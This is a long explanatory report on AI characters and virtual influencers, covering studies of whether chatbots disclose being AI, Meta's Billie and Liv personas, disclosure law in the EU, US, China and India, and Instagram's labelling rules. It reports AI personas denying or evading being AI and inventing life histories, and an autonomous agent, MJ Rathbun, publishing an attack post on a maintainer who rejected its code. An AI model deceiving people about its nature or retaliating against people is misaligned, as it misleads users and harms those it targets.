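| A role, and "Always stay in character." | Lower again |
| A role, and "Never say you are AI." | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from almost 90 per cent with no instructions to below 5 per cent with the last instruction. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's clause, which forbids Claude to deny being an AI, but the test counted evasive answers as failures along with outright claims to be human. A model that changed the subject every time would have scored zero without lying, though the person asking would still not have known they were talking to an AI.

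The models were also less likely to disclose in scams and other deceptive settings, where the truth would protect people most, than in customer service, even when they had no instruction to hide anything. The wording of the question explained 26 per cent of the variation among text models' answers, compared with 18 per cent for the choice of model. An operator who tests Tilda with one well-chosen question may therefore get a reassuring answer that few followers will see.

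Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked less direct questions. He gave sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a professional identity with human experience, then asked four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, or as an ordinary AI assistant, the models mentioned being AI in more than 99 per cent of answers. When given a profession, they did so in 36.2 per cent. The rate was 60.1 per cent for a financial adviser and 24 per cent for a neurosurgeon, and some models playing a neurosurgeon described medical school and surgical training that had never happened.

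These figures somewhat exaggerate the concealment. Diep's software judged each answer separately, so a model that said it was AI in its first answer and didn't repeat it in the second counted as disclosing only once. Diep also found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent, while adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2 per cent. A model playing a surgeon can apparently treat honesty as a matter of giving sound medical advice, so an operator who wants it to be honest about being AI has to ask for that specifically.

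Diep's indirect questions are closer to what many people say when they have doubts. *RealityTest* gave 784 people a scene and told them to find out whether they were talking to a human. Only 31 per cent of the responses asked directly. Another 18 per cent asked something personal, such as "Are you married?", and 11 per cent set a test, such as asking for a video call. More than a third contained no clear probe, partly because some people misunderstood the task. People were less direct in dating scenes, probably because asking directly would insult a real match.

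This is a problem for any rule that depends on a sincere question. A follower who asks Tilda whether she ever married may be making conversation or checking whether she is real. If the model replies in character that she lost her husband in 2011, it misleads the follower who was checking.

Companies have released newer models since these tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so the rates for particular models may already be out of date. The effect of instructions will probably last longer, because operators pay for models that follow them.

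### Liv, who said she was AI

Liv, another Meta character, was much more open than Billie. She was one of a few AI profiles left after the company removed most of the 2023 group. According to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*, people rediscovered the remaining profiles around New Year 2025, after Meta executive Connor Hayes told the *Financial Times* that AI characters would eventually exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do.

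Liv's biography and a pinned post both described her as an "AI managed by Meta". This gave her followers two of the facts that Miquela's followers had lacked for years, that she was artificial and who ran her. The rest of the profile called her a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". It also included AI-generated pictures of a girl in a ballet costume and a scene at an ice rink, according to EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*, which cites a report in *Rolling Stone*.

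In early January, Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Liv how she celebrated her African American heritage. Althouse (2025), *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me*, reproduces the reply, in which Liv described family meals for Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and praised her mother's fried chicken. Attiah knew that Liv had no mother. In her column, she asked whether this was a new era of "digital blackface", and a few days later she discussed the exchange in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025).

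An AI label could not have resolved that objection, because Liv already had one. Miquela's critics had also complained that a company chose her ethnicity for its appeal. With Liv, the company chose her identity, and a model then made up her childhood in its replies to each user who asked.

The most widely quoted part of the conversation was Liv's account of her makers. According to Fortune (2025), she described a team of twelve that included ten white men. A model has no staff list unless someone gives it one, and a character with Liv's biography would plausibly say something like this to a sceptical Black journalist. Although the answer sounded like a confession, it may have been true or the model may have invented it along with the detail about fried chicken, so a reader who wants to know who made a character needs to hear it from the company.

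Meta removed the accounts. Its spokeswoman said a bug had prevented people from blocking them, and the *Financial Times* article was about a long-term vision, not a new product. Neither statement addressed the complaint about Liv's identity.

### Should a companion keep reminding people?

Attiah never forgot that Liv was an AI, but people who talk to a companion chatbot for months might forget what they are talking to. New York therefore requires companion chatbots to state that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. Researchers disagree about whether these reminders help.

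The case for them is that a truthful answer helps only people who ask, and a notice at the start soon disappears, as Bue's did. *RealityTest* describes companionship as a setting in which users know at first that they are talking to AI but "awareness may fade". That description rests on seven of 356 reports, which is enough to show that some people lose that awareness but not that many do.

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued against reminding users that chatbots are not human in a February 2026 opinion paper, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their main worry, that the reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. The Independent explains that someone who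 turns to a chatbot because they are unhappy may become unhappier when reminded, while confiding in it, that it is fundamentally separate from them.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders can be useful in some contexts. Laestadius's concern is with the periodic reminders that New York and California have asked for (WUWM, 2026). She and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out which wording works and how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). Their argument is plausible, but it is not trial evidence.

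In the closest trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. They did not test reminders either. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with other people.

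Supporters of reminders could argue from this that a chatbot's influence comes from seeming human, so regular reminders that it isn't would weaken that influence. Opponents could reply that the reminders would also remove any good the influence does. The trial doesn't show who is right, because the researchers assigned people to use a chatbot but didn't control how human it seemed to them. A month later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against treating every companion user as an addict who needs interrupting. But an average across 183 volunteers is weak evidence about the few people who depend on a chatbot most.

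A timer would also have worked poorly for Bue. His whole conversation with Billie was about a thousand words long, which takes a few minutes to read. He might have seen one notice at the start and no other before she gave him the address, unless he returned often enough for each visit to count as a new conversation. A reminder that appeared when he asked if she was real, or when she proposed a meeting, would have reached him in time. It would also spare people who are only confiding in a chatbot about a bad day from unneeded reminders, which is Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern.

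### An agent that attacked a programmer

Billie and Liv mostly answered people who wrote to them, but in February 2026 a character called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a man who had turned down its work.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh saw that the proposal was AI-generated and closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post. According to 404 Media, the post complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

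Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. Shambaugh published the operator's account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. It describes in unusual detail how the operator built the character. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own, and had its own accounts on an isolated machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything Rathbun did. Scheduled reminders prompted Rathbun to look for projects, submit code, answer comments and write a blog. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

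A file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Its only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Nobody had used a trick to get around the model's safety training. The agent was playing a character who never backs down, so its reaction to a rejection was easy to predict.

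The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence that the agent acted on its own is that it researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have, and that the posts contained the kind of factual errors that models make. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can check the story, and the published personality file could be made up.

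These are Shambaugh's own estimates, and he was the target. But he had studied the account's activity closely and could not rule out a human author. Rathbun had said openly that it was an AI agent, but readers still did not know who ran it or whether anyone had approved its words. A human may even have been posing as the bot, as happened with Horse_ebooks. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

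The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the operator's statement to mid-February. The agent, Rathbun, had kept running for six days after the attack. During that time Shambaugh could complain only to the agent, which published an apology but left the original post online.

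## What does the law require an AI character to disclose?

Scott Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had attacked him, but he could not find out who ran it. Most laws on AI characters would not have helped him, because each covers a particular fact that an audience may lack. Some require operators to disclose that software is answering, some that a face is synthetic, and some that a company is paying. An operator can obey all of them and still leave followers with a badly mistaken idea of a character.

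The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which also binds companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system (or have one developed) and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. A company that builds a chat service for a character and publishes AI pictures of her is both a provider and a deployer.

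| Duty under Article 50 | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes so that people notice | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

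The EU set the later date for older systems in the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that lawmakers delayed no other part of Article 50. The extension for older systems ended on 2 December, so all of these duties now apply.

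Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcing.

Many of the answers that matter for AI characters come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), not from the Act itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

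### Learning that software is answering

If an AI system talks to people, its provider must design it so that they learn it is AI by the start of the first conversation. According to the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but a line in the terms of use or calling the system an "assistant" is not. The European Commission expects periodic reminders when people may become attached to a character, or when users include children or elderly people.

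The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or the conversation suggests the person is confused. Big sis Billie, who told the confused Thongbue Wongbandue that she was real, would have violated both requirements.

Anthropic's rule for Claude applies when a user "sincerely" wants to know whether they are talking to an AI, but the Commission's guidelines don't use that word. Read literally, they would require Tilda Rask to break character in a ghost story every time her co-author asked "Are you real?", even if he had told her not to. The Commission also wants disclosures to be proportionate and to avoid disrupting the experience where possible, so an operator could argue against interrupting a willing player, though interrupting is safer.

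The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk, to disclose "the person on whose behalf" they are acting, which is what Shambaugh needed to know. But Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI, so a developer could reasonably object that the Commission has added a duty. The duty would also be hard to enforce against someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, because it falls on the provider of the agent software, who can make the agent ask for its user's name but can't easily check the answer.

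The rule does not cover replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent. If one of Tilda's copywriters has a language model draft an answer, reads it carefully and sends it, the follower does not have to be told that a model was used.

California has two narrower laws. Its bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this law. The law doesn't cover deception for other purposes, so it would not have applied to the Zurich researchers' invented trauma survivors, who weren't trying to sell anything or influence a vote. It also defines a bot as an account on which software produces all or substantially all of the activity, so Tilda, who has two human copywriters,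 might not count as one.

The second law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* lists the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator must give "a clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

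An earlier version of California's bill would have required that notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours afterwards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law requires the three-hour reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, while New York's law on companions requires them for all users. In California, whether an adult who is no longer sure what he is talking to must be given a notice depends on what a court thinks a reasonable person would believe. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply that test.

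### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not tell people they are interacting with AI if this is already obvious to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its example from entertainment is a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, where no other human could be taking part. Realistic avatars in virtual reality do not qualify. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if the character is available to the public and some people who can reach it, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, would find it less obvious that they are interacting with AI.

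The exception applies only when it is obvious that a character is automated, so being obviously fictional is not enough. If a language model writes the messages of a plainly fictional character like Guggimon, he still needs a notice, because a fan may reasonably suppose that a person typed them.

An alternate reality game is therefore unlikely to qualify for this exception. Players know that human actors and writers have voiced the characters in these games since The Beast. If a language model with a cloned voice played Mike Royal, the security guard in that game, today, the robots in the plot and the 2142 setting would not make it obvious to players that they were on the phone with an AI.

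California's companion law excludes chatbots in video games only if they can't discuss anything except the game, as Skadden explains. A character in an alternate reality game usually talks about whatever the player brings up. The operator would also have to tell a court which topics belong to the game, which could be hard if its slogan is that it isn't a game, as it may be.

### Learning that a face is synthetic

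The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. Tilda is invented, so on an ordinary reading she does not resemble an existing person and falls outside the definition. But the European Commission counts anyone who "can plausibly exist" as existing, so the definition covers realistic invented people but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

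That interpretation serves the law's purpose, since a convincing stranger can deceive people as well as a copy of a celebrity can. But it requires a very broad reading of the word "existing", and most of the labelling duty for virtual influencers depends on that reading. If the Court of Justice rejected it, some of Tilda's pictures might still count as deepfakes because the harbours and lighthouses in them resemble real ones.

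The definition covers only content made or altered with AI. Artists who built a face entirely with older computer graphics, as many makers of virtual influencers did before generative AI, would have no duty to disclose that under this definition.

People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt too. Sam, the student who sold pictures of Emily Hart, would not be exempt, because he earned money from her. An operator outside the EU can also fall under the rule just by posting on the open internet. But Tom MacMaster took no payment for *A Gay Girl in Damascus*. On the Commission's reading, a hoaxer like him could now illustrate Amina's life with AI portraits without having to label them, even though MacMaster's readers spent six days searching for her.

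The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out the form of the label. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the law by following the code, while other companies have to show it by other means and may face more requests for information. The Commission and a board of member states have approved the code as adequate.

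Signatories must use a free EU icon or an equivalent label built around the letters "AI". The label must appear on the content itself, or look as if it does, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking. On a video, it appears at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, and again after any advertising break. The repeated label should reach people who tune in late, as some viewers of *Ghostwatch* did. In tests in several EU countries, people found icons with a word such as "modified" clearer than the letters alone, so the official versions add "generated" or "modified".

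The invisible marks that providers must add are less useful to a follower, because they help software recognise AI content. Deployers can't rely on them in place of a visible label. According to the code, text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) is often too short to carry a reliable watermark, and most of Tilda's comments would be that short.

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required a business that creates an advertisement with a "synthetic performer" to disclose the figure conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a digitally created figure that seems to be a human performing but is not recognisable as any real performer, so applying the law does not require deciding whether an invented person exists. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, quotes this definition and notes that the law covers advertising distributed in New York wherever it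 was made.

New York's penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives individuals no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state. Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, calls New York the first state with such a rule but warns that several provisions are open to interpretation. The law covers only advertisements, and it can be hard to tell whether a virtual influencer's post is one. A picture of Tilda in an unbranded jumper, for example, may or may not be part of a two-year advertising campaign for raincoats.

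Under the bill published by the New York State Senate, the duty to disclose also depends on "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic. In the EU, a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency is not a deployer. Both rules can exempt a brand from disclosure if it didn't ask how its agency made the pictures, though in the EU the agency would still have to label them.

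### The lighter duty for fiction

Article 50 requires disclosure even when a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the European Commission's code, the label can appear beside the picture instead of on it, or on a cinema ticket or an exhibition leaflet. Audiences must still get the label by the time they first see the deepfake. The code also lists end credits as a possible place, which is hard to reconcile with that deadline unless the audience has already been told.

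The word "evidently" causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission excludes anything "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience" and considers the work's style, where people encounter it, and what they expect there. A feature film in a cinema easily meets this test, but the setting and the audience's expectations both count against a story told through ordinary social media accounts.

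If the older cases had used AI-generated performers, the drama in *Sanningen om Marika* would have qualified for the lighter duty. The studio debate would not, because it imitated a factual programme well enough to convince people. Bree's videos would not have qualified in June 2006, but they probably would have after her makers admitted that she was a character. An operator gets the lighter duty once the audience knows it is watching fiction, when there is less surprise to protect.

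The rule requires an operator to disclose the AI but not the plot, so such a game can comply without revealing its story. A small "AI generated" label beside a portrait of Jeanine Salla would not have told players who killed Evan Chan. The Commission also judges content by the audience an operator can reasonably foresee, so a game that sends its material only to people who have signed up, much as Majestic did, could tell them about the AI on the registration page. A game designed for strangers to discover by chance could not rely on that notice.

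But the lighter duty applies only to deepfakes. Article 50 has no equivalent for conversation, so a fictional character who chats must give the same notice as a bank's AI helpdesk, unless it is obvious that the character is an AI. Developers could label a game's pictures discreetly and still have to interrupt its first phone call to tell the player that the caller is an AI.

The rule does little for advertising. The European Commission's examples of content that does not qualify include a video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, "focused solely" on what the product does. Because of the word "solely", an agency might still qualify by putting the product into a short drama, and the Commission's guidelines treat some advertisements as evidently creative. When content is partly informative and partly creative, the informative side prevails under the guidelines. They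 contain no such rule for content that is partly commercial, so operators will probably test where the limit is.

New York exempts advertisements for expressive works, such as films, if the synthetic performer also appears in the work. Jeanine Salla would have been a difficult case because she was a character in The Beast but not in the film it promoted. Her makers would have had to argue that the game was itself the expressive work.

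### Learning who paid, and whether anyone tasted it

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has no special label for AI characters. Its Endorsement Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser, whether that endorser is a person or only appears to be one. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) explains that the updated Guides therefore cover virtual influencers, and that advertisers must clearly disclose any payment or control behind them. The FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) similarly advises human influencers to disclose their ties to brands.

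The definition of an endorsement depends on what consumers believe, so it excludes praise they recognise as fiction. In one example from the Guides, two shoppers in a commercial discuss a detergent. Viewers recognise that the scene is invented, so the shoppers' praise is not an endorsement. An operator could argue that the same reasoning applies to a clearly labelled AI character. The argument is fairly strong for a talking rabbit but weaker for Tilda, because her followers have read about her knees for two years and may take her advice as they would a neighbour's.

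If the message is an endorsement, a label is not enough. When an advertisement says or implies that the endorser uses a product, the Guides require that to be true. In August 2026, MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* quoted a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits".

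This was a remark to the press, not a ruling, but Protzmann, an NAD attorney, had set out the same position in June. A disclosure can clarify a claim but can't make a false one true. A virtual influencer who claims to be human, or to speak from experience, still misleads people even with the words "AI-generated" beneath her.

Pictures can make the same false claim without words. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) compares AI advertising with older NAD cases about mascara, which held that consumers took a model's eyelashes as evidence of what the product could do. If false lashes had improved the result, the picture misled them. A picture of an AI-generated woman can mislead consumers in the same way, because no mascara produced her lashes.

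The NAD can't impose fines, and the Guides only explain how the FTC interprets a general ban on deception. The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, is tougher. It forbids companies to spread testimonials if they knew, or should have known, that the testimonials misrepresent whether the speaker exists or has used the product. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, more than ten times New York's fine for a repeated failure to disclose a synthetic performer.

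### China and India

China and India place more of the duties on platforms. Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content, including text, that could confuse people, and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content they find or suspect to be AI-generated. India's amended information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require prominent labels on synthetic pictures, sound and video that could pass for real. Large platforms must ask users to declare such content and must take steps to verify their answers.

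Neither set of rules settles what a synthetic person may claim. *AI数字人“亲测有效”？* (三湘都市报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report questioning AI figures' claims that products are "personally tested and effective", describes digital figures posing as doctors to sell contact lenses and medicated plasters. Experts told the newspaper that this might be false advertising and that the real people behind the figures should be liable.

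### Tilda praises a ginger beer

Suppose a ginger beer company pays for Tilda to promote its drink in December 2026. Her agency generates a picture of her on a harbour wall with a bottle and writes the caption "Nothing warms me up like this after a wet walk." The post reaches followers in Dublin, New York and San Francisco, and at night they discuss it with a language model.

| What Tilda does | What the operator must do |
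|---|---|
| Appears in the picture | Label it as AI-generated in the EU, and disclose the synthetic performer in New York |
| Chats at night | In the EU, say that she is AI at the start and whenever someone asks; in California, say so if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Promotes the drink for money | Disclose the payment to American followers |
| Says that it warms her up | Change the caption, because she has never drunk anything |

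Tilda can't use the EU's lighter disclosure duty for fiction, because a follower scrolling past has no reason to think that a photorealistic pensioner with a bottle is a fictional character. If the image model makes the drink look better than the real one, the European Commission treats the image as a possible deepfake of the product, however Tilda herself is labelled.

The agency therefore marks the picture "AI generated", adds "synthetic performer" and "paid partnership", and changes the caption to "Made with fresh ginger", a claim the company can prove. The night-time chat opens with a notice that Tilda is an AI character. The chat also discloses the payment if she recommends the drink.

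These labelling rules still leave much undisclosed. The "paid partnership" label names the ginger beer company, but the raincoat company owns Tilda. None of the rules requires her profile to disclose this when she isn't selling anything. The EU's duty to name whoever is behind an agent might apply to her chats if she also carried out tasks, but not to her pictures.

Tilda's followers also aren't told that copywriters at an advertising agency write some of her replies. Someone who tells the AI about his divorce at midnight may continue the conversation at ten the next morning without knowing that a person is now reading his messages and answering as Tilda. Article 50 requires providers to disclose an AI that could be mistaken for a human, but it doesn't require them to disclose that a human is answering in the AI's place.

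The Act doesn't require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so Tilda's older pictures have none. Her newer pictures are labelled "AI generated", but a follower in Dublin can't tell from that label that Tilda doesn't exist. Apart from New York's advertising rule, none of the laws discussed here requires the agency to say so.

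## How do platforms get AI characters to identify themselves?

Since 31 August 2026, Instagram has required operators whose profiles feature an AI-generated person to say so on the profile, a disclosure most laws don't require. Instagram can stop recommending profiles that don't comply. Two weaker kinds of label came before this rule.

### Labels on posts

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, began by labelling individual posts. In early 2024 it said it would label pictures that carried the watermarks and metadata image generators leave in their files. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that people "want to know where the boundary lies" between human and synthetic content, according to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) recounts similar advice from the Oversight Board, an independent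 body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. After considering an edited clip of President Biden with his granddaughter, the board recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

Meta's labels appeared in May 2024 and at first read "Made with AI". Meta also put them on content with minor AI edits, which surprised the people who had made it. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how the company changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording was fairer to photographers but less useful to viewers, because the same label now applied to photos with a retouched sky and images of a woman who doesn't exist.

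According to Meta, Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times in 29 days of October 2024, and people tapped on it or otherwise responded about 60 million times. The 0.006 per cent that Michael Wessel cited therefore appears to be a share of displays, not of people. People can also read a label without tapping it, so the figure doesn't show how many noticed it.

Virtual influencers could avoid these labels fairly easily. On a help page, Meta required people to label realistic video and audio but said that it "does not require a label for images". An operator who posted only photographs could leave them all unlabelled unless Meta's software found a marker. Even if a photograph of Tilda Rask had a label, followers would learn only how someone had made it, not that she doesn't exist.

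### Labels on profiles

In spring 2026 Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts. The label stated that the profile "posts content that was generated or modified with AI", according to Susan Hill's *Instagram tests an ‘AI creator’ badge and leaves it up to creators*. MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reported Instagram's promise that using the label would not affect recommendations. Instagram therefore neither rewarded operators for using the label nor penalized them for leaving it off. Hill observed that the people most likely to mislead were the least likely to opt in.

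Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* noted that the Oversight Board had made a similar criticism of Meta's reliance on self-disclosure. The Board had also recommended better detection, and Meta had not yet replied. Instagram told creators in an in-app message that the new label "builds trust". Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* argued that a company serious about trust could make the label compulsory or restrict accounts that refused it.

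Four months later Instagram did roughly that. It also changed the label's name from "AI creator" to "AI-generated profile", because the old name could suggest a real human who uses AI, as TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas* (2026) pointed out. The new label is for profiles whose featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI". People who use AI to edit photographs or help with captions don't need it, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. Operators who had chosen the old label can review the new one and remove it if it doesn't fit.

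As worded, the rule covers Tilda and Emily Hart, the invented nurse. It doesn't clearly cover a photorealistic character made with older computer graphics, although followers could mistake her for a human just as easily.

Instagram said users had told it they disliked taking a profile for a real person's and later learning that it wasn't. This is the company's own summary, but it fits the experiments in which people reacted badly when an apparent human turned out to be virtual. There were also more practical reasons to act. Net Influencer mentions a *WIRED* investigation that found more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men promoting a dating app called Goose, some of them reportedly through private messages. *The New York Times* had identified hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures who promoted supplements or made health claims.

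The profile label also appears beside the account's posts, but only when a post has no AI label of its own, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Instagram tells AI-generated profiles to label up or lose reach*. This is unfortunate because the profile label is more informative. If Tilda's agency labels a picture, people who see it in the feed learn that AI made or edited it, but they have to open the profile to learn that the woman doesn't exist. They would see the profile label straight away if the agency left the picture unlabelled.

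### What an unlabelled profile loses

When Instagram detects an AI-generated person on an unlabelled profile, it notifies the operator and may stop recommending the account to people who don't follow it. These recommendations appear in Reels, Explore and the main feed, and a new character has few other ways to find followers. Operators can avoid the restriction by adding the label before Instagram detects the character. They can also lift it afterwards by adding the label or by winning an appeal through Account Status, the page where Instagram lists restrictions on an account.

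Meta told CNET that detection would begin over the following weeks, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). The lack of a label on a famous AI account on 31 August therefore did not show that enforcement had failed. iGeeksBlog's *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles* noted that Instagram has not said how far a profile's reach will fall or whether it will treat every detected profile alike.

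The penalty is weakest against characters who are already popular. Jessica Foster, the invented soldier, had more than a million followers, and under this rule her operator could have kept posting to all of them. The notification goes to the operator, so it doesn't inform followers who believe the character is real. An operator can also build an audience of people who believe this, wait to be caught, and then turn on the label to get recommended again.

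On 2 December Instagram and Facebook extended the penalty to individual posts. Realistic AI-generated images now need a label, as video and audio already did. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that an unlabelled post loses reach until its creator discloses the AI or wins a review, and that accounts that repeatedly omit labels will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. Creators therefore risk more by waiting to be caught. Cartoonish content and lightly edited pictures remain exempt. Facebook is also renaming its own account label "AI-generated Page".

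Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rules well, because its platforms are full of fake veterans and faith healers and its own staff recently called its automated moderation a "mess". Meta disputes this and says AI has helped. The December rules are only days old, so it is too early to judge their results.

### When hiding pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) mathematically models an operator's decision whether to disclose AI under such rules. In the model, viewers value openly labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of its quality. If the operator hides the AI and the platform detects it, viewers also resent the concealment and value the content at only *k* times *f*. If the AI goes undetected, they value the content in full.

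A simplified version, offered here as an illustration, shows when hiding pays. Set the quality of a post at 1, leave out any penalty from the platform, and let *d* be the probability of detection. Disclosing is then worth *f*. Hiding is worth *kf* with probability *d* and 1 with probability 1 − *d*, which makes an average of

*d* × *kf* + (1 − *d*) = 1 − *d*(1 − *kf*).

Hiding pays when this is greater than *f*, which happens when

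*d* < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *kf*).

Suppose a label reduces a post's value by 30%, so *f* is 0.7, and being caught halves the remaining value, so *k* is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

| Chance of detection | Value of disclosing | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 46 per cent | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Three in five | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The cost of making the post and the platform's commission rate don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whether or not the creator discloses. The value of *k* is a guess, but the value of *f* is plausible, since the NYU study's 31.5 per cent fall in clicks would put it just below 0.7 if clicks measured value.

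When detection is unlikely, viewers' resentment alone is not enough to discourage hiding, and a platform needs to add a penalty of its own. Even if viewers thought a concealed post worthless once they found out, so that *k* was zero, hiding would still be worth more than disclosing whenever the chance of detection was below 30 per cent. With detection at one in three and the other figures unchanged, the penalty would have to equal a quarter of the post's full value for disclosing to be worth as much as hiding.

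Instagram probably needs a larger penalty than that, because when it catches an operator without a label, it tells only the operator. Followers who later see an ordinary label can't tell whether the operator added it voluntarily or after being caught, so they have no particular reason to feel resentful. This makes *k* equal to 1, and the penalty has to be worth 0.6 of the post's value. Losing all recommendations could easily hurt a new account that much, but it might have little effect on an established one.

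### What the full model adds

In the full model, the platform chooses the penalty, and creators can also make their content without AI, which costs them more. For Tilda's agency, that would mean hiring an actress. Audiences differ in how much they mind AI. Wu and colleagues find that when some creators make each of the three choices, those whose audiences mind AI most avoid it, those in the middle use it secretly, and those whose audiences mind least disclose it, since they have the least to lose by doing so.

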